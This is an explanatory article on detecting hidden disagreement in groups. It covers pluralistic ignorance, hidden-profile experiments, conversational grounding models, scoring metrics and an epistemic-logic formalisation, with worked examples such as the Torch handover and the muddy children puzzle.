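# Inferring What a Group Believes from Its Conversation and Detecting Hidden Disagreement

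## What hidden disagreement in a group is

A group has a hidden disagreement when its members' beliefs differ but they do not openly express the difference in conversation. Psychologists have studied hidden disagreement for about a century, mostly with questionnaires. More recently, computer scientists have started to build systems that look for it in the conversation itself. These systems use what people say to estimate what each of them believes and what they have jointly accepted, and point to places where they may differ.

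Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Illusion of Alignment*. A technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it, and the engineer agrees. Torch is an old machine-learning library for the programming language Lua, but people often use the name for PyTorch, its modern relative for Python. The lead means the Lua version, because the client's old code runs on it. The engineer spends the week on PyTorch, and the handover fails. Neither was careless. Someone reading the transcript would find an instruction and an acceptance, with no hedge, correction or request for clarification.

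The lead and the engineer do not know that they differ, so theirs is a case of unnoticed divergence. In other groups, somebody knows that they disagree and keeps quiet, which is withheld dissent. In a third kind of case, one member holds a relevant fact that nobody else has and that never comes up. This is disagreement only in a loose sense, since the members may all favour the same option, but their beliefs differ and they might well favour another option if the fact came out. A method that finds one of these three can miss the other two.

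### Unnoticed divergence

People use the same word for different things more often than they suspect. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one a target, either an animal or an American politician, and 36 pairs from the same category. For each pair, participants chose which member was more similar to the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each pair appeared twice, and each time participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

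Participants repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not picking at random. Two different participants agreed only about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance on a two-option question. Yet people expected about two thirds of the others to agree with them, even for answers that almost nobody shared. Marti and colleagues estimated from the way the answers clustered that at least ten to thirty variants of the meaning of common nouns exist in the population.

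Applying this to meetings takes some care. Whether a finch resembles a whale doesn't matter in most jobs, and two colleagues who disagree about it can still hand over a project without trouble. Overconfidence about agreement seems more likely to carry over, because people who expect others to agree with them have no reason to check.

It also means that an observer can't find the disagreement by asking people whether they agree, because both will sincerely say yes. The observer needs a question whose answer depends on the private interpretation. The lead and the engineer would have given different answers to "Which codebase will you have open on Monday?" The observer puts a probe question like this to each participant separately, so that different answers reveal the disagreement. However, to think of the question, someone must already have some idea of where the two people might differ.

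### Withheld dissent

The best-studied form of withheld dissent occurs in pluralistic ignorance, where most members privately reject a view but wrongly think that most others hold it. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, recounts one of the earliest cases, published by Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport in 1931. In a student survey, most white fraternity members claimed to have no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities, yet they consistently voted against admitting them. They wrongly believed that they were in the minority.

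Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* describes a 2005 study by Westphal and Bednar, which found that directors of struggling firms privately doubted their firm's strategy but assumed their fellow directors were confident in it. Nobody raised the issue, and the firms kept failing strategies for longer than the directors individually thought wise.

This can happen even among people who sit in the same room, partly because people interpret their own silence and other people's silence differently. In an experiment by Miller and McFarland, confused participants admitted that fear of embarrassment had stopped them from asking the experimenter for help, but they assumed that the others hadn't asked because they weren't confused. People also overestimate how plainly their feelings show, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. Managers, for instance, think their negative feedback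 is clearer than it is. So a team member may drop a hint, believe it counted as an objection, and leave thinking the group has overruled it, when nobody noticed it. It would be hard to say whether that dissent is withheld or unnoticed.

Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, built a mathematical model of how such misperceptions form. Each simulated person has a public action *x* (1 for backing a new norm, −1 for backing the old one, 0 for silence), a private attitude *y* between −1 and 1, and a belief *ỹ* about the average attitude in the population. The person chooses the action with the highest utility:

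*u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx*

Here *b* is the benefit of the new norm, and *c* is what a person loses by taking either side in public. *k₁* and *k₂* are the weights the person gives to their own attitude and to what others seem to think. Silence scores zero. Suppose someone mildly favours the new norm (*y* = 0.5) but thinks others oppose it (*ỹ* = −0.6), with *b* = 0, *c* = 0.2 and *k₁* = *k₂* = 0.5. Backing the new norm scores −0.25 and backing the old one scores −0.15, so the person stays silent. If *k₂* doubles to 1, backing the old norm scores 0.15, so the person publicly supports it despite privately favouring the new one.

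After each round, people's attitudes and their beliefs about others both shift, but at different speeds. Beliefs about others move partly towards the average of what people publicly express, which leaves out everyone who stayed silent. These beliefs (*ỹ*) can lag behind actual attitudes (*y*) even when everybody speaks honestly, so pluralistic ignorance can arise without withheld dissent if people update too slowly on what others think. The gap rises quickly to a high peak and then closes in "loose" cultures, which tolerate deviance, but is smaller and lasts longer in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms.

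These simulations involve 10,000 people who all observe the same average, and Gavrilets and colleagues chose the parameters on theoretical grounds instead of estimating them from data. A five-person meeting may behave quite differently. Some survey evidence fits the simulations. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger and colleagues, 2025) found that people in 11 countries underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil. In a larger dataset covering 55 countries, people in looser cultures misjudged others' willingness to pay for climate action slightly more. Gavrilets and colleagues already knew of that result and offer their model as a possible explanation, so it is not a successful prediction.

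Detecting withheld dissent is in one way easier than detecting unnoticed divergence, because the dissenter knows that they disagree. Asking them privately is often enough, if they trust that their answer will stay private. To establish pluralistic ignorance, researchers ask each member what they think and what they think the average member thinks, then compare the real average with the perceived one. If five colleagues rate a plan at 3 out of 10 on average, but guess on average that the group would rate it at 7, the group has overestimated its own support for the plan. Miyajima and Yamaguchi (2017) point out in *I Want to but I Won't* that subtracting one answer from the other for each person is riskier. On a six-point scale, someone at 6 who puts the others at 4 gets the same difference as someone at 5 who puts them at 3, but only the second person thinks the others are against the idea.

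Most of this evidence comes from surveys at a single point in time, and some of the measured gap may be estimation error. Still, it gives a strong reason to distrust the transcript. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* applies the point to robots that learn a community's norms by asking people about them. Such a robot would keep following norms that many members wish their community would abandon.

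### Information that only one member holds

In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the information that shows which option is best is scattered across the group's members. The classic experiment is by Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 items, and candidate A's was the most favourable. In some groups, every member read all three profiles in full. In others, each member read only part of them, and the experimenters distributed the items so that B looked best to everyone, although the four members together had all the items.

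| Candidate | Full profile: positive / neutral / negative items | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 4 |
| B | 4 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 |
| C | 4 / 8 / 4 | 1 / 8 / 1 |

When every member had all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose A, compared with 18% of 38 groups when not every member had all of it. Those 38 include groups in which two members' sheets favoured B and the other two members' sheets favoured C. Stasser and Titus had expected this conflict to draw out more facts, but it did not.

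Discussion could have corrected the members' view of A, since each had read two good things about A that the others had not. The experimenters had also warned participants that their descriptions might differ. But in the groups whose sheets all favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. The seven groups that chose A each had at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

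Decisive facts can go unmentioned without anyone concealing them. Stasser and Titus explain this with two biases in what people bring up. First, members tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Second, a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one person comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to four people comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

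The quality of a group's decision does seem to depend on the unshared facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. Every member received half of the information, and the rest was divided among them. The groups mostly discussed the common half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decision.

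If an observer asked the members of such a group which option they preferred, most would say B, and the observer might reasonably stop there. Asking them privately about their doubts would not help much, because most members have none. The observer has to find out what each person *knows*, fact by fact, and compare it with what has come up in the discussion. The members cannot easily do this themselves, because none of them can tell which facts only they know.

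### Belief, common ground and theory of mind

A proposition is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the client's code runs on Lua Torch". An individual belief is a proposition that one person takes to be true. A shared belief is a proposition that every member believes, whether or not they know that the others do. In logic, a proposition is a common belief when everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. If five directors each doubt a strategy, and each thinks that the other four are confident in it, they have a shared belief that the strategy is doubtful but no common belief about it.

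Common ground is what the participants in a conversation accept and take one another to accept. People can accept something without believing it. For example, a team may accept Friday as the deadline and plan around it while two members privately think it hopeless. In the Torch case, both people would say that "the engineer will learn Torch" is in their common ground. They both accept that sentence, but each takes it to express a different proposition.

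An outside observer needs theory of mind to work this out. This is the ability to infer what others believe, want or know, including what they believe about other people's beliefs. *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Premack and Woodruff, 1978) introduced the term, defining it as imputing mental states to oneself and to others. The usual test is a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, and while she is away, Ann moves it to a box. Asked where Sally will look for the marble, the child should say the basket, because Sally did not see Ann move it. Children can do this by the age of about four (Leslie, 1994). The Torch conversation is a harder version of the same problem because no visible event shows the observer how the beliefs came to differ. The observer has to keep track of what the lead and the engineer each mean, and what each thinks the other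 means.

### From talk to intervention

To catch the Torch problem and act on it, a system would start with what was said, who said it, and perhaps gestures. From these it would extract propositions, for instance that the engineer will learn Torch this week. It would estimate what each person believes about those propositions, and use those estimates to infer the group's common ground. Then it would look for points of difference, here the two readings of "Torch". It would intervene only after checking a suspected difference with the participants, for example with a probe question. The intervention might be to show both of them their answers.

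Real systems often cover only part of this chain or skip a step. Liu and colleagues, for example, go almost directly from the conversation to the probe questions. When each step uses the output of the one before, errors carry over. For example, a system that records "the engineer will learn PyTorch" in its list of propositions has already lost the ambiguity it needed to find.

### How researchers score these systems

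Suppose a meeting contains ten hidden disagreements, and a system raises eight flags, six of them correct. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 6/8 or 75%. Recall is the share of real disagreements that the system found, 6/10 or 60%. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 67% here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system can't score well by flagging everything. If it raised 100 flags that included all ten real disagreements, recall would be 100% and precision 10%. Their ordinary average would be 55%, but F1 would be 18%.

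Measuring recall requires a complete list of the hidden disagreements, which nobody has for a real meeting. Researchers can instead write artificial dialogues with disagreements planted in them, but then they don't know how well the scores carry over to real meetings.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two people who label the same material agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two annotators might mark 100 utterances as showing disagreement or not. Both say yes to 10 and both say no to 80, and each says yes to 5 that the other rejects, so they agree on 90%. Each says yes 15% of the time, so two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 74.5% (0.15² + 0.85²). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745),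 or about 0.61.

The Dice coefficient measures the overlap between two sets, such as the propositions that a system has placed in the common ground and those that human annotators have placed there. It is twice the number of items the sets share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If the system lists four propositions, the annotators list six, and three appear on both lists, Dice is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. Dice equals the F1 score when one of the sets is treated as the truth. In this example, if the annotators' list is the truth, the system's precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/6, so F1 is also 0.6.

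## How speakers show that they understand each other

When the engineer agreed to learn Torch, the lead had some evidence that the engineer had understood. Grounding is the exchange of evidence by which speakers establish that they have understood something well enough for their purpose. Clark and Schaefer proposed an influential model of grounding in *Contributing to Discourse* (1989). In most earlier theories, a speaker adds to the common ground simply by saying the right sentence at the right time. But the listener can misunderstand. If Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job, Bob might hear "She's sleeping", or think Ann means Diane, or think Connie is leaving her husband. Ann and Bob then have different ideas of what they have established, and whatever they say next builds on that misunderstanding.

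### Presentation and acceptance

In Clark and Schaefer's model, people build conversations out of contributions, each with two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of understanding it, and the speaker accepts that evidence as sufficient. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks how much time Norman gets off. The other man says "pardon", hears the question again, and replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". If he had replied "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have known that the other man had still misunderstood the question.

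"Acceptance" here only means accepting that one has understood. Bob can accept Ann's utterance in this sense and still think what she said is false.

Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence of understanding and grade them roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column shows how the engineer might have given each kind after hearing "Learn Torch before you debug it".

| Evidence | What the listener does | The engineer's version |
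|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps listening, with no sign of trouble | Keeps looking at the lead |
| Relevant next contribution | Moves on to something that fits | "When is the handover?" |
| Acknowledgement | Nods or makes a brief sound of assent | "Yeah" |
| Demonstration | Shows what they took the speaker to mean | "I'll start with the PyTorch tutorials" |
| Display | Repeats some or all of the words | "Learn Torch, then debug" |

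Only the demonstration would have exposed the misunderstanding. The ranking treats repeating the instruction as the strongest evidence, but that would only have repeated the ambiguous word. Traum criticises the ranking for this reason in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*. A demonstration is usually better evidence than a display, because it shows some understanding as well as hearing. Repetition works well for a phone number, where only the exact digits matter.

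Traum's bigger worry is that a relevant next contribution can be hard to tell apart from obliviousness. He suggests asking whether the reply would have been just as relevant if the earlier utterance had never happened. "About a hundred miles" makes sense only after a question about distance, so it is strong evidence that the listener understood the question. "When is the handover?" would make sense even if the lead had never mentioned Torch, so it is weak evidence at best.

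Acknowledgements such as "yeah" take little effort and are frequent. Clark and Schaefer cite an analysis of British conversations in which, during turns of 30 words or more, listeners produced an acknowledgement after a median of nine words. Listeners mostly use them when they are confident they have understood and think the speaker isn't expecting strong evidence of understanding. A "yeah" is therefore decent evidence that the listener noticed no problem, but a listener who has unknowingly understood something different can be expected to say it too.

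### Understanding that is sufficient for current purposes

Because perfect understanding is impossible, people aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes" (Clark and Brennan, 1991, *Grounding in Communication*). How strict that criterion is depends on what they are doing. For example, callers to directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, but repeating details back like this would be odd in gossip.

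According to the principle of least collaborative effort, participants try to minimise the total work they do together on a contribution, from its start until they both accept it. This explains why speakers often say something rough and let the listener query it, since polishing the sentence first might take longer than a quick question.

Both ideas imply that people will leave some divergences unchecked. People stop looking for evidence once they believe they understand each other well enough, and both can be wrong about this. Their current purpose may also require less understanding than a later one. "Learn Torch" was clear enough for the lead and the engineer's conversation, but not for the handover. Two people can also apply different standards to the same exchange. In Clark and Brennan's example, a five-year-old thinks he has understood how to play a game while his father still has serious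 doubts.

Traum gives a formula for how useful it would be to perform an act *α*, such as asking a question, in order to ground some content *μ*:

*U(α, μ) = GC(μ) × [G(μ, α) − G(μ)] / C(α)*

*GC(μ)* is the grounding criterion, or how well the participants need to ground the content. *G(μ)* is how well the content is already grounded, *G(μ, α)* is how well it would be grounded after the act, and *C(α)* is the act's cost. Traum adds that grounding beyond the criterion has no value, so neither *G* term can exceed *GC(μ)*.

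Suppose the criterion is 0.9 and the cost of asking is 0.2. For an address heard over a bad line, *G* might be 0.5. Reading the address back would raise *G* to the 0.9 cap, so the utility is 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 1.8. The lead and the engineer would have put their own *G* at perhaps 0.95, which is already above the cap, so the utility of asking "Which Torch?" is zero, whatever the cost. But people can only use their own estimate of *G*, and Marti and colleagues found that they overestimate how far others share their meanings.

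People may also apply different standards to different parts of one discussion. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a study by Monk and colleagues in which participants planned the layout of a bank. A shared space for writing a report improved their later recall of the arguments, but made no significant difference to their recall of the solutions. Monk and colleagues suggest that, without the shared space, participants made sure that everyone accepted each solution but let an argument through unless somebody clearly objected. If that is right, a group's agreement about what to do is better grounded than its agreement about why. (Language models seek clarification at a different rate from people, so none of this carries over directly to conversations with them.)

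### Grounding acts as a procedure

Clark and Schaefer's model is hard for a program to use during a live conversation, because the end of a presentation is often clear only afterwards. Someone says "Move the boxcar to Corning". If the listener says "ok", the presentation was complete. If the speaker goes on with "and load it with oranges", it was not. Traum therefore labels each utterance as it arrives with one or more grounding acts:

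- **Initiate**: begin a new unit of content.
- **Continue**: add related content to an open unit.
- **Acknowledge**: show or claim understanding of what the other person said.
- **Repair**: correct the content, or a possible misunderstanding of it.
- **Request repair**: signal a lack of understanding.
- **Request acknowledgement**: prompt the other person to acknowledge.
- **Cancel**: abandon the unit, leaving it ungrounded.

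The program keeps a state for each unit and looks up how the next act changes it. These are the main transitions, where "speaker" means whoever initiated the unit:

| Current state | Next act | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | Speaker initiates | Needs listener's acknowledgement |
| Needs listener's acknowledgement | Speaker continues or repairs | Needs listener's acknowledgement |
| Needs listener's acknowledgement | Listener acknowledges | Grounded |
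| Needs listener's acknowledgement | Listener requests repair | Needs speaker's repair |
| Needs listener's acknowledgement | Listener repairs | Needs speaker's acknowledgement |
| Needs speaker's repair | Speaker repairs | Needs listener's acknowledgement |
| Needs speaker's acknowledgement | Speaker acknowledges | Grounded |
| Grounded | Speaker repairs | Needs listener's acknowledgement |

Kruijff-Korbayová (2004), in *Computational Model of Grounding*, gives an example with a repair. The speaker says to move the boxcar to Bath, and the unit needs the listener's acknowledgement. The listener asks "Bath?", so the unit needs the speaker's repair. The speaker says "Oh, Corning", and the unit needs an acknowledgement again. The listener says "OK", and the unit is grounded. The program updates its state after every utterance, without waiting for the next one.

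Labeling an utterance correctly is harder than looking up the transition for that label. If the listener repeats "to Corning", that could be an acknowledgement, a correction or a question, and each leads to a different state. Traum also admits that treating content as either grounded or ungrounded is too simple, and he regards "grounded" as a best guess that a later repair can overturn.

In the Torch conversation, the procedure would go from "initiate" to "acknowledge" to "grounded" in two steps. This would correctly record that the lead and the engineer believed they understood each other, even though they were mistaken.

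### Accepting a proposition and believing it

Even when people understand each other, their talk may not show what they believe. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose account of common ground Clark and Schaefer draw on, distinguishes accepting a proposition from believing it. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true for some purpose and ignoring, for the time being, the possibility that it is false. People often accept things because they believe them, but they can have other reasons. A manager who thinks the budget will grow may accept "the budget is fixed" so that the team can plan. Someone else may let a small error stand because correcting it would disrupt the conversation.

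Stalnaker's common ground has the same endless layers as common belief, but it starts from acceptance: everyone accepts the proposition, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. People can accept something in one meeting and its opposite in the next without changing their minds, but they can't change their beliefs to suit the people they are with.

This limits every inference from what people say to what they believe. An observer who hears "yes, Friday" has to establish that the person understood the proposal, then that they accepted it, and then that they believe Friday is realistic. The last step requires the extra assumption that this person, in this setting, would have spoken up if they disagreed. That assumption would have been false for the directors of the struggling firms in the previous section when they met as a board. A longer transcript helps only if it contains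 something the person would probably have said or done differently if they didn't believe the proposition.

Walker's *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* found that listeners in natural problem-solving conversations often gave no explicit sign of accepting or rejecting what they had heard. Speakers had to infer acceptance or rejection from what the listener said next.

### A worked example with three people

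Maya, Owen and Priya are planning a charity's open day. Maya says they should move it to the 14th, and Owen says "yeah" over her last word. His "yeah" is evidence that he heard the date and thinks he understood it, but it is no evidence about Priya. Because he said it while Maya was still talking, it is mostly a signal for her to carry on, and it is very weak evidence that he likes the date.

Maya adds that they should keep the event small, and Priya nods. *Computational Models of Grounding in Dialogue* (Traum, 2015) describes a virtual character with two nods, one that acknowledges what the speaker has said and one that only invites the speaker to continue. Priya's nod could be either. If it is an acknowledgement, it probably covers the date as well as the size, since Clark and Schaefer take an acknowledgement to cover everything said since the listener's previous one, and this is Priya's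 first.

Maya now asks whether everyone is happy with that. Owen says "yeah" again, but this time he is answering a question about the plan. We can reasonably infer that he accepts the plan for the purposes of the meeting, and it is somewhat more likely than before that he believes it is a good one. Priya says nothing. She may agree and think Owen has answered for them both, she may be reading an email, or she may think the 14th is a terrible choice because it falls in the school holidays.

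Then Owen says he will tell the caterer to expect forty people. Maya had about fifteen in mind. Owen has demonstrated what he took "small" to mean, so Maya can correct him. If he had said only "I'll ring the caterer", his reply would still have been relevant, but they would have left with different events in mind.

By the end, an observer has good evidence of what Owen understood and fair evidence of what he accepts. Priya nodded once and stayed silent once, which fits support and opposition about equally well. Whether the three of them have jointly committed to the 14th is a separate question.

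### When one person answers for the group

Traum's model covers only two people. To apply it to a group, one could run a separate copy for each listener, and the date would then still need Priya's acknowledgement until she nodded. A program that kept a single state for the whole group would have marked the date as grounded at Owen's first "yeah".

But real groups do not insist on hearing from everyone. Novick, Walton and Ward, in *Contribution Graphs in Multiparty Discourse*, extended Clark and Schaefer's model to larger groups, using transcripts of the White House tapes from the Watergate scandal. In their model, the speaker needs enough evidence of understanding from the intended listeners *collectively*, so one listener may give less than usual if others have given plenty and seem to have understood. This saves effort, but it also means Maya can follow the normal rules of conversation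 and still move on without knowing what Priya thinks. Some participants on the tapes dropped out of the conversation for long stretches. The former attorney general John Mitchell sat through one entire meeting and spoke only occasionally.

Novick and colleagues leave open how speakers combine evidence of understanding from several listeners. A speaker who can't watch everyone at once may miss nods and glances, and so need stronger evidence from each person. Alternatively, a little evidence from each may be enough. Listeners might also ask fewer questions in a group, because the people around them seem to understand or because they don't want to look slow.

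There is some evidence that one person can ground something on behalf of others. In *Uncommon ground*, Eshghi (2009) found that people who sat out an exchange between two others could reach the same level of grounding as the two who were talking. Eshghi proposes that people in a conversation sometimes form a "party", a subgroup that acts as a unit, so that what one member says can update the context for the whole party. In further experiments, people inside and outside the interacting party ended up with different contexts from the same conversation. So if Owen and Priya run the catering together, his "yeah" may be decent evidence that she has understood the plan too, though it doesn't show whether she agrees with it.

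### What silence can mean

Clark and Schaefer point out that several theories of conversation, including Stalnaker's, treat silence as consent: they assume that an assertion enters the common ground unless there is evidence to the contrary. How safe this assumption is depends partly on how often people respond. Traum reports that over 93% of substantive turns in a set of spoken problem-solving dialogues drew a grounding response, compared with 41% of communications in a mystery-solving task where participants used typed messages and a shared whiteboard.

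Suppose that listeners who have *not* understood stay silent half the time. If listeners who have understood stay silent 7% of the time, as the spoken figure might suggest, then silence is about seven times as likely from someone who has not understood. If they stay silent 59% of the time, as in the typed task, silence is almost no evidence either way. This is only an illustration, because both figures combine listeners who understood with those who didn't, but it shows why a system can't use one rule for silence in every setting. In a group, it also matters whether somebody else has already answered.

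Speakers face the same ambiguity when they get no response. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who pass on one of several competing items, such as slang terms, and update their beliefs about which ones others know. Sometimes the sender doesn't see the receiver's response and has to interpret its absence. When responses were often missing and senders took this as rejection, the population tended to settle on a single common ground. When senders took it as acceptance and there were many items to choose from, common ground collapsed, and most of the simulated people ended up with unrelated ideas of what everyone else knew. A likely reason is that a sender who treats every silence as acceptance grows more confident without learning anything about the receiver. The simulation used simple items, so the results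 may not transfer to a meeting, where a silent colleague can still speak up later.

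## Describing who believes what in formal logic

Suppose Priya doubts that the 14th is a good date, Maya thinks Priya is happy with it, and Priya knows that Maya thinks so. Sentences like this are hard to follow, and a small change in wording can change the case described from withheld dissent to unnoticed divergence. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, provides a way to state them exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the field's foundational text is a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who described what people know or believe in terms of the possibilities they have not ruled out.

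### Worlds, arrows and operators

A model contains a set of possible worlds, and each relevant statement is either true or false in each world. The model also contains a set of arrows for each person *i*. Logicians call this set *i*'s accessibility relation, or *Rᵢ*. An arrow from world *w* to world *v* means that if *w* were the actual world, *i* would consider *v* possible. Person *i* believes a statement *p* at *w* if *p* is true in every world that *i*'s arrows from *w* lead to.

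The operators for groups combine the members' arrows in different ways:

| Formula | Meaning | *p* must be true in every world that… | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bᵢp* | *i* believes *p* | *i*'s arrows from *w* lead to | *Rᵢ* |
| *Ep* | Everyone believes *p* (shared belief) | anyone's arrows from *w* lead to | Union of all the *Rᵢ* |
| *Cp* | *p* is a common belief | a chain of one or more arrows from *w* leads to, whoever the arrows belong to | Transitive closure of that union |
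| *Dp* | *p* is a distributed belief | everyone's arrows from *w* lead to | Intersection of all the *Rᵢ* |

*Cp* is equivalent to the infinite conjunction *Ep* ∧ *EEp* ∧ *EEEp* and so on, where ∧ means "and", because each extra *E* adds one step along the arrows. Stalnaker's common ground needs one more operator, for acceptance.

Knowledge works the same way, with *K* in place of *B*, except that what a person knows must be true. Every world therefore needs an arrow to itself, so that nobody can rule out the actual world. The usual conditions on belief are weaker. They require that people not believe contradictions and that they be right about what they do and don't believe.

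### A model with two worlds and three people

Let *h* be the statement "the 14th falls in the school holidays". It is true in world 1, the actual world, and false in world 2. Priya has checked the calendar and can tell the worlds apart, so her only arrow from each world leads back to that world. Maya and Owen haven't checked, so their arrows lead from each world to both worlds. The subscripts *p*, *m* and *o* stand for Priya, Maya and Owen.

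| Formula | At world 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Bₚh* | True | Priya's only arrow leads to world 1, where *h* is true |
| *Bₘh* | False | One of Maya's arrows leads to world 2 |
| *Bₒh* | False | One of Owen's arrows leads to world 2 |
| *Eh* | False | Maya and Owen don't believe *h* |
| *Ch* | False | World 2 is one step away |
| *Dh* | True | World 1 is the only world that all three consider possible |

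Every world here has an arrow to itself, so these are also results about knowledge. A group's distributed knowledge is what someone would know if they knew everything that each member knows. In this case Priya has all of the group's distributed knowledge, but Halpern and Moses (1990) point out in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that a group can have distributed knowledge that none of its members has. For example, if one member knows *q* and another knows that *q* implies *r*, the group has distributed knowledge of *r*. Stasser and Titus's groups had distributed knowledge of this kind about candidate A.

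Now suppose Owen wrongly believes that the holidays end before the 14th, so his arrows from both worlds lead only to world 2. At world 1 he believes ¬*h*, where ¬ means "not". All three now have no world that they jointly consider possible, so *every* proposition counts as a distributed belief, including both *h* and ¬*h*. Distributed belief is useful for finding unshared information, but it becomes uninformative once members contradict each other.

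The arrows also show what Priya and Owen think about each other. Priya's arrow leads to world 1, where Owen believes ¬*h*, so she knows he is mistaken. Owen's arrow leads to world 2, where Priya believes ¬*h*, so he thinks she agrees with him. If Priya says nothing, her disagreement is withheld dissent.

### Hidden disagreement in symbols

Two people disagree about *p* when *Bᵢp* ∧ *Bⱼ*¬*p*. If one of them had expressed the difference openly in front of the other, it would normally have become a common belief. We can therefore define a hidden disagreement as one that is not a common belief:

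*Bᵢp ∧ Bⱼ¬p ∧ ¬C(Bᵢp ∧ Bⱼ¬p)*

The kind of hidden disagreement depends on what the group's members believe about each other. The table also includes pluralistic ignorance for a group of two.

| Situation | *i*'s view of *p* | What *i* thinks *j* believes | *j*'s view of *p* | What *j* thinks *i* believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed divergence | *Bᵢp* | *BᵢBⱼp* | *Bⱼ*¬*p* | *BⱼBᵢ*¬*p* |
| Withheld dissent | *Bᵢp* | *BᵢBⱼp* | *Bⱼ*¬*p* | *BⱼBᵢp* |
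| Pluralistic ignorance | *Bᵢp* | *BᵢBⱼ*¬*p* | *Bⱼp* | *BⱼBᵢ*¬*p* |

In the Torch case, *i* is the lead, *j* is the engineer and *p* is "the job is to learn the Lua version". The smallest model of this case has three worlds. The lead's arrow goes from the actual world to the one the lead thinks they are in, where *p* is true and both people believe it. The engineer's arrow goes to the one the engineer thinks they are in, where *p* is false and both people believe that. The actual world has to be separate from these two because in it the lead and the engineer believe different things.

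In this model, every chain of arrows from the actual world leads to one of the two imagined worlds, and the lead and the engineer agree about *p* in both. They therefore have a false common belief that they agree, so asking each what they think the other would say is no better at revealing the disagreement than asking whether they agree.

Pluralistic ignorance is the reverse. For a larger group, its definition is that every member *i* believes *p* and, for every other member *j*, *BᵢBⱼ*¬*p*. The members agree about *p*, and their only mistakes are about each other. A private question about *p* would separate the lead from the engineer, but it would get the same answer from every member of a group in pluralistic ignorance. (This is the strict version, in which every member is mistaken, not just most of them.)

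Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen, in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, argue that this formula is too broad. They imagine 50 young Danes who have never met, have no Facebook profile, and think Facebook is a waste of time. Since 89% of Danes aged 16 to 19 had a profile in 2010, each assumes that the others disagree. The formula fits, but nobody in this group has misled anyone. Bjerring and colleagues therefore add the conditions that all members act against their private belief and take the others' actions as strong evidence of what the others believe.

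Philosophers disagree about whether people in a state of pluralistic ignorance must be irrational, which matters because epistemic logic normally assumes ideally rational people. Bjerring and colleagues say they need not be, since behaviour is usually a good guide to belief. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2018) argues that they are irrational in the standard cases. A 2022 talk, *A Logical Model of Pluralistic Ignorance*, used a simple model to show that arguments for irrationality depend on assumptions about how well people know their own minds. Logicians can represent pluralistic ignorance as long as the beliefs involved are consistent, and Hansen's *A Logic-Based Approach to Pluralistic Ignorance* (2014) showed that they are in several versions of it.

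### Public announcements

When someone truthfully announces *p* to the whole group, we delete every world where *p* is false from the model, along with any arrows to it. The formula [!*p*]*q* means that after a truthful announcement of *p*, *q* is true. If Priya reads the calendar aloud in the original two-world model, world 2 disappears. Everyone's arrows now lead only to world 1, so *Eh* and *Ch* both become true.

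An announcement can be informative even when everybody already knows that it is true. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a well-known puzzle, described here with two children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and they answer at the same time.

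There are four possible worlds: both children are muddy, only Alice is, only Bob is, or neither is. The father's statement rules out the world where neither is muddy. Both children answer no to his first question. If only Bob were muddy, he would have seen that Alice was clean and answered yes, so his "no" rules out that world. Alice's "no" likewise rules out the world where only she is muddy. Only the world where both are muddy is left, so both children answer yes to the second question.

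Before the announcement, both children could already see that at least one child was muddy (*m*). But Alice thought it possible that only Bob was muddy, in which case Bob would have seen no mud and would not have known *m*. So *Em* was true, but *EEm* was not. If the father had instead told each child *m* separately and in secret, they would have learned nothing new and would have kept answering no forever.

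The same reasoning suggests that a chair can change a meeting by saying aloud what everyone privately knows. This may not always be enough, because Hansen showed that pluralistic ignorance can persist after announcements of what the members believe.

### Why private messages do not create common knowledge

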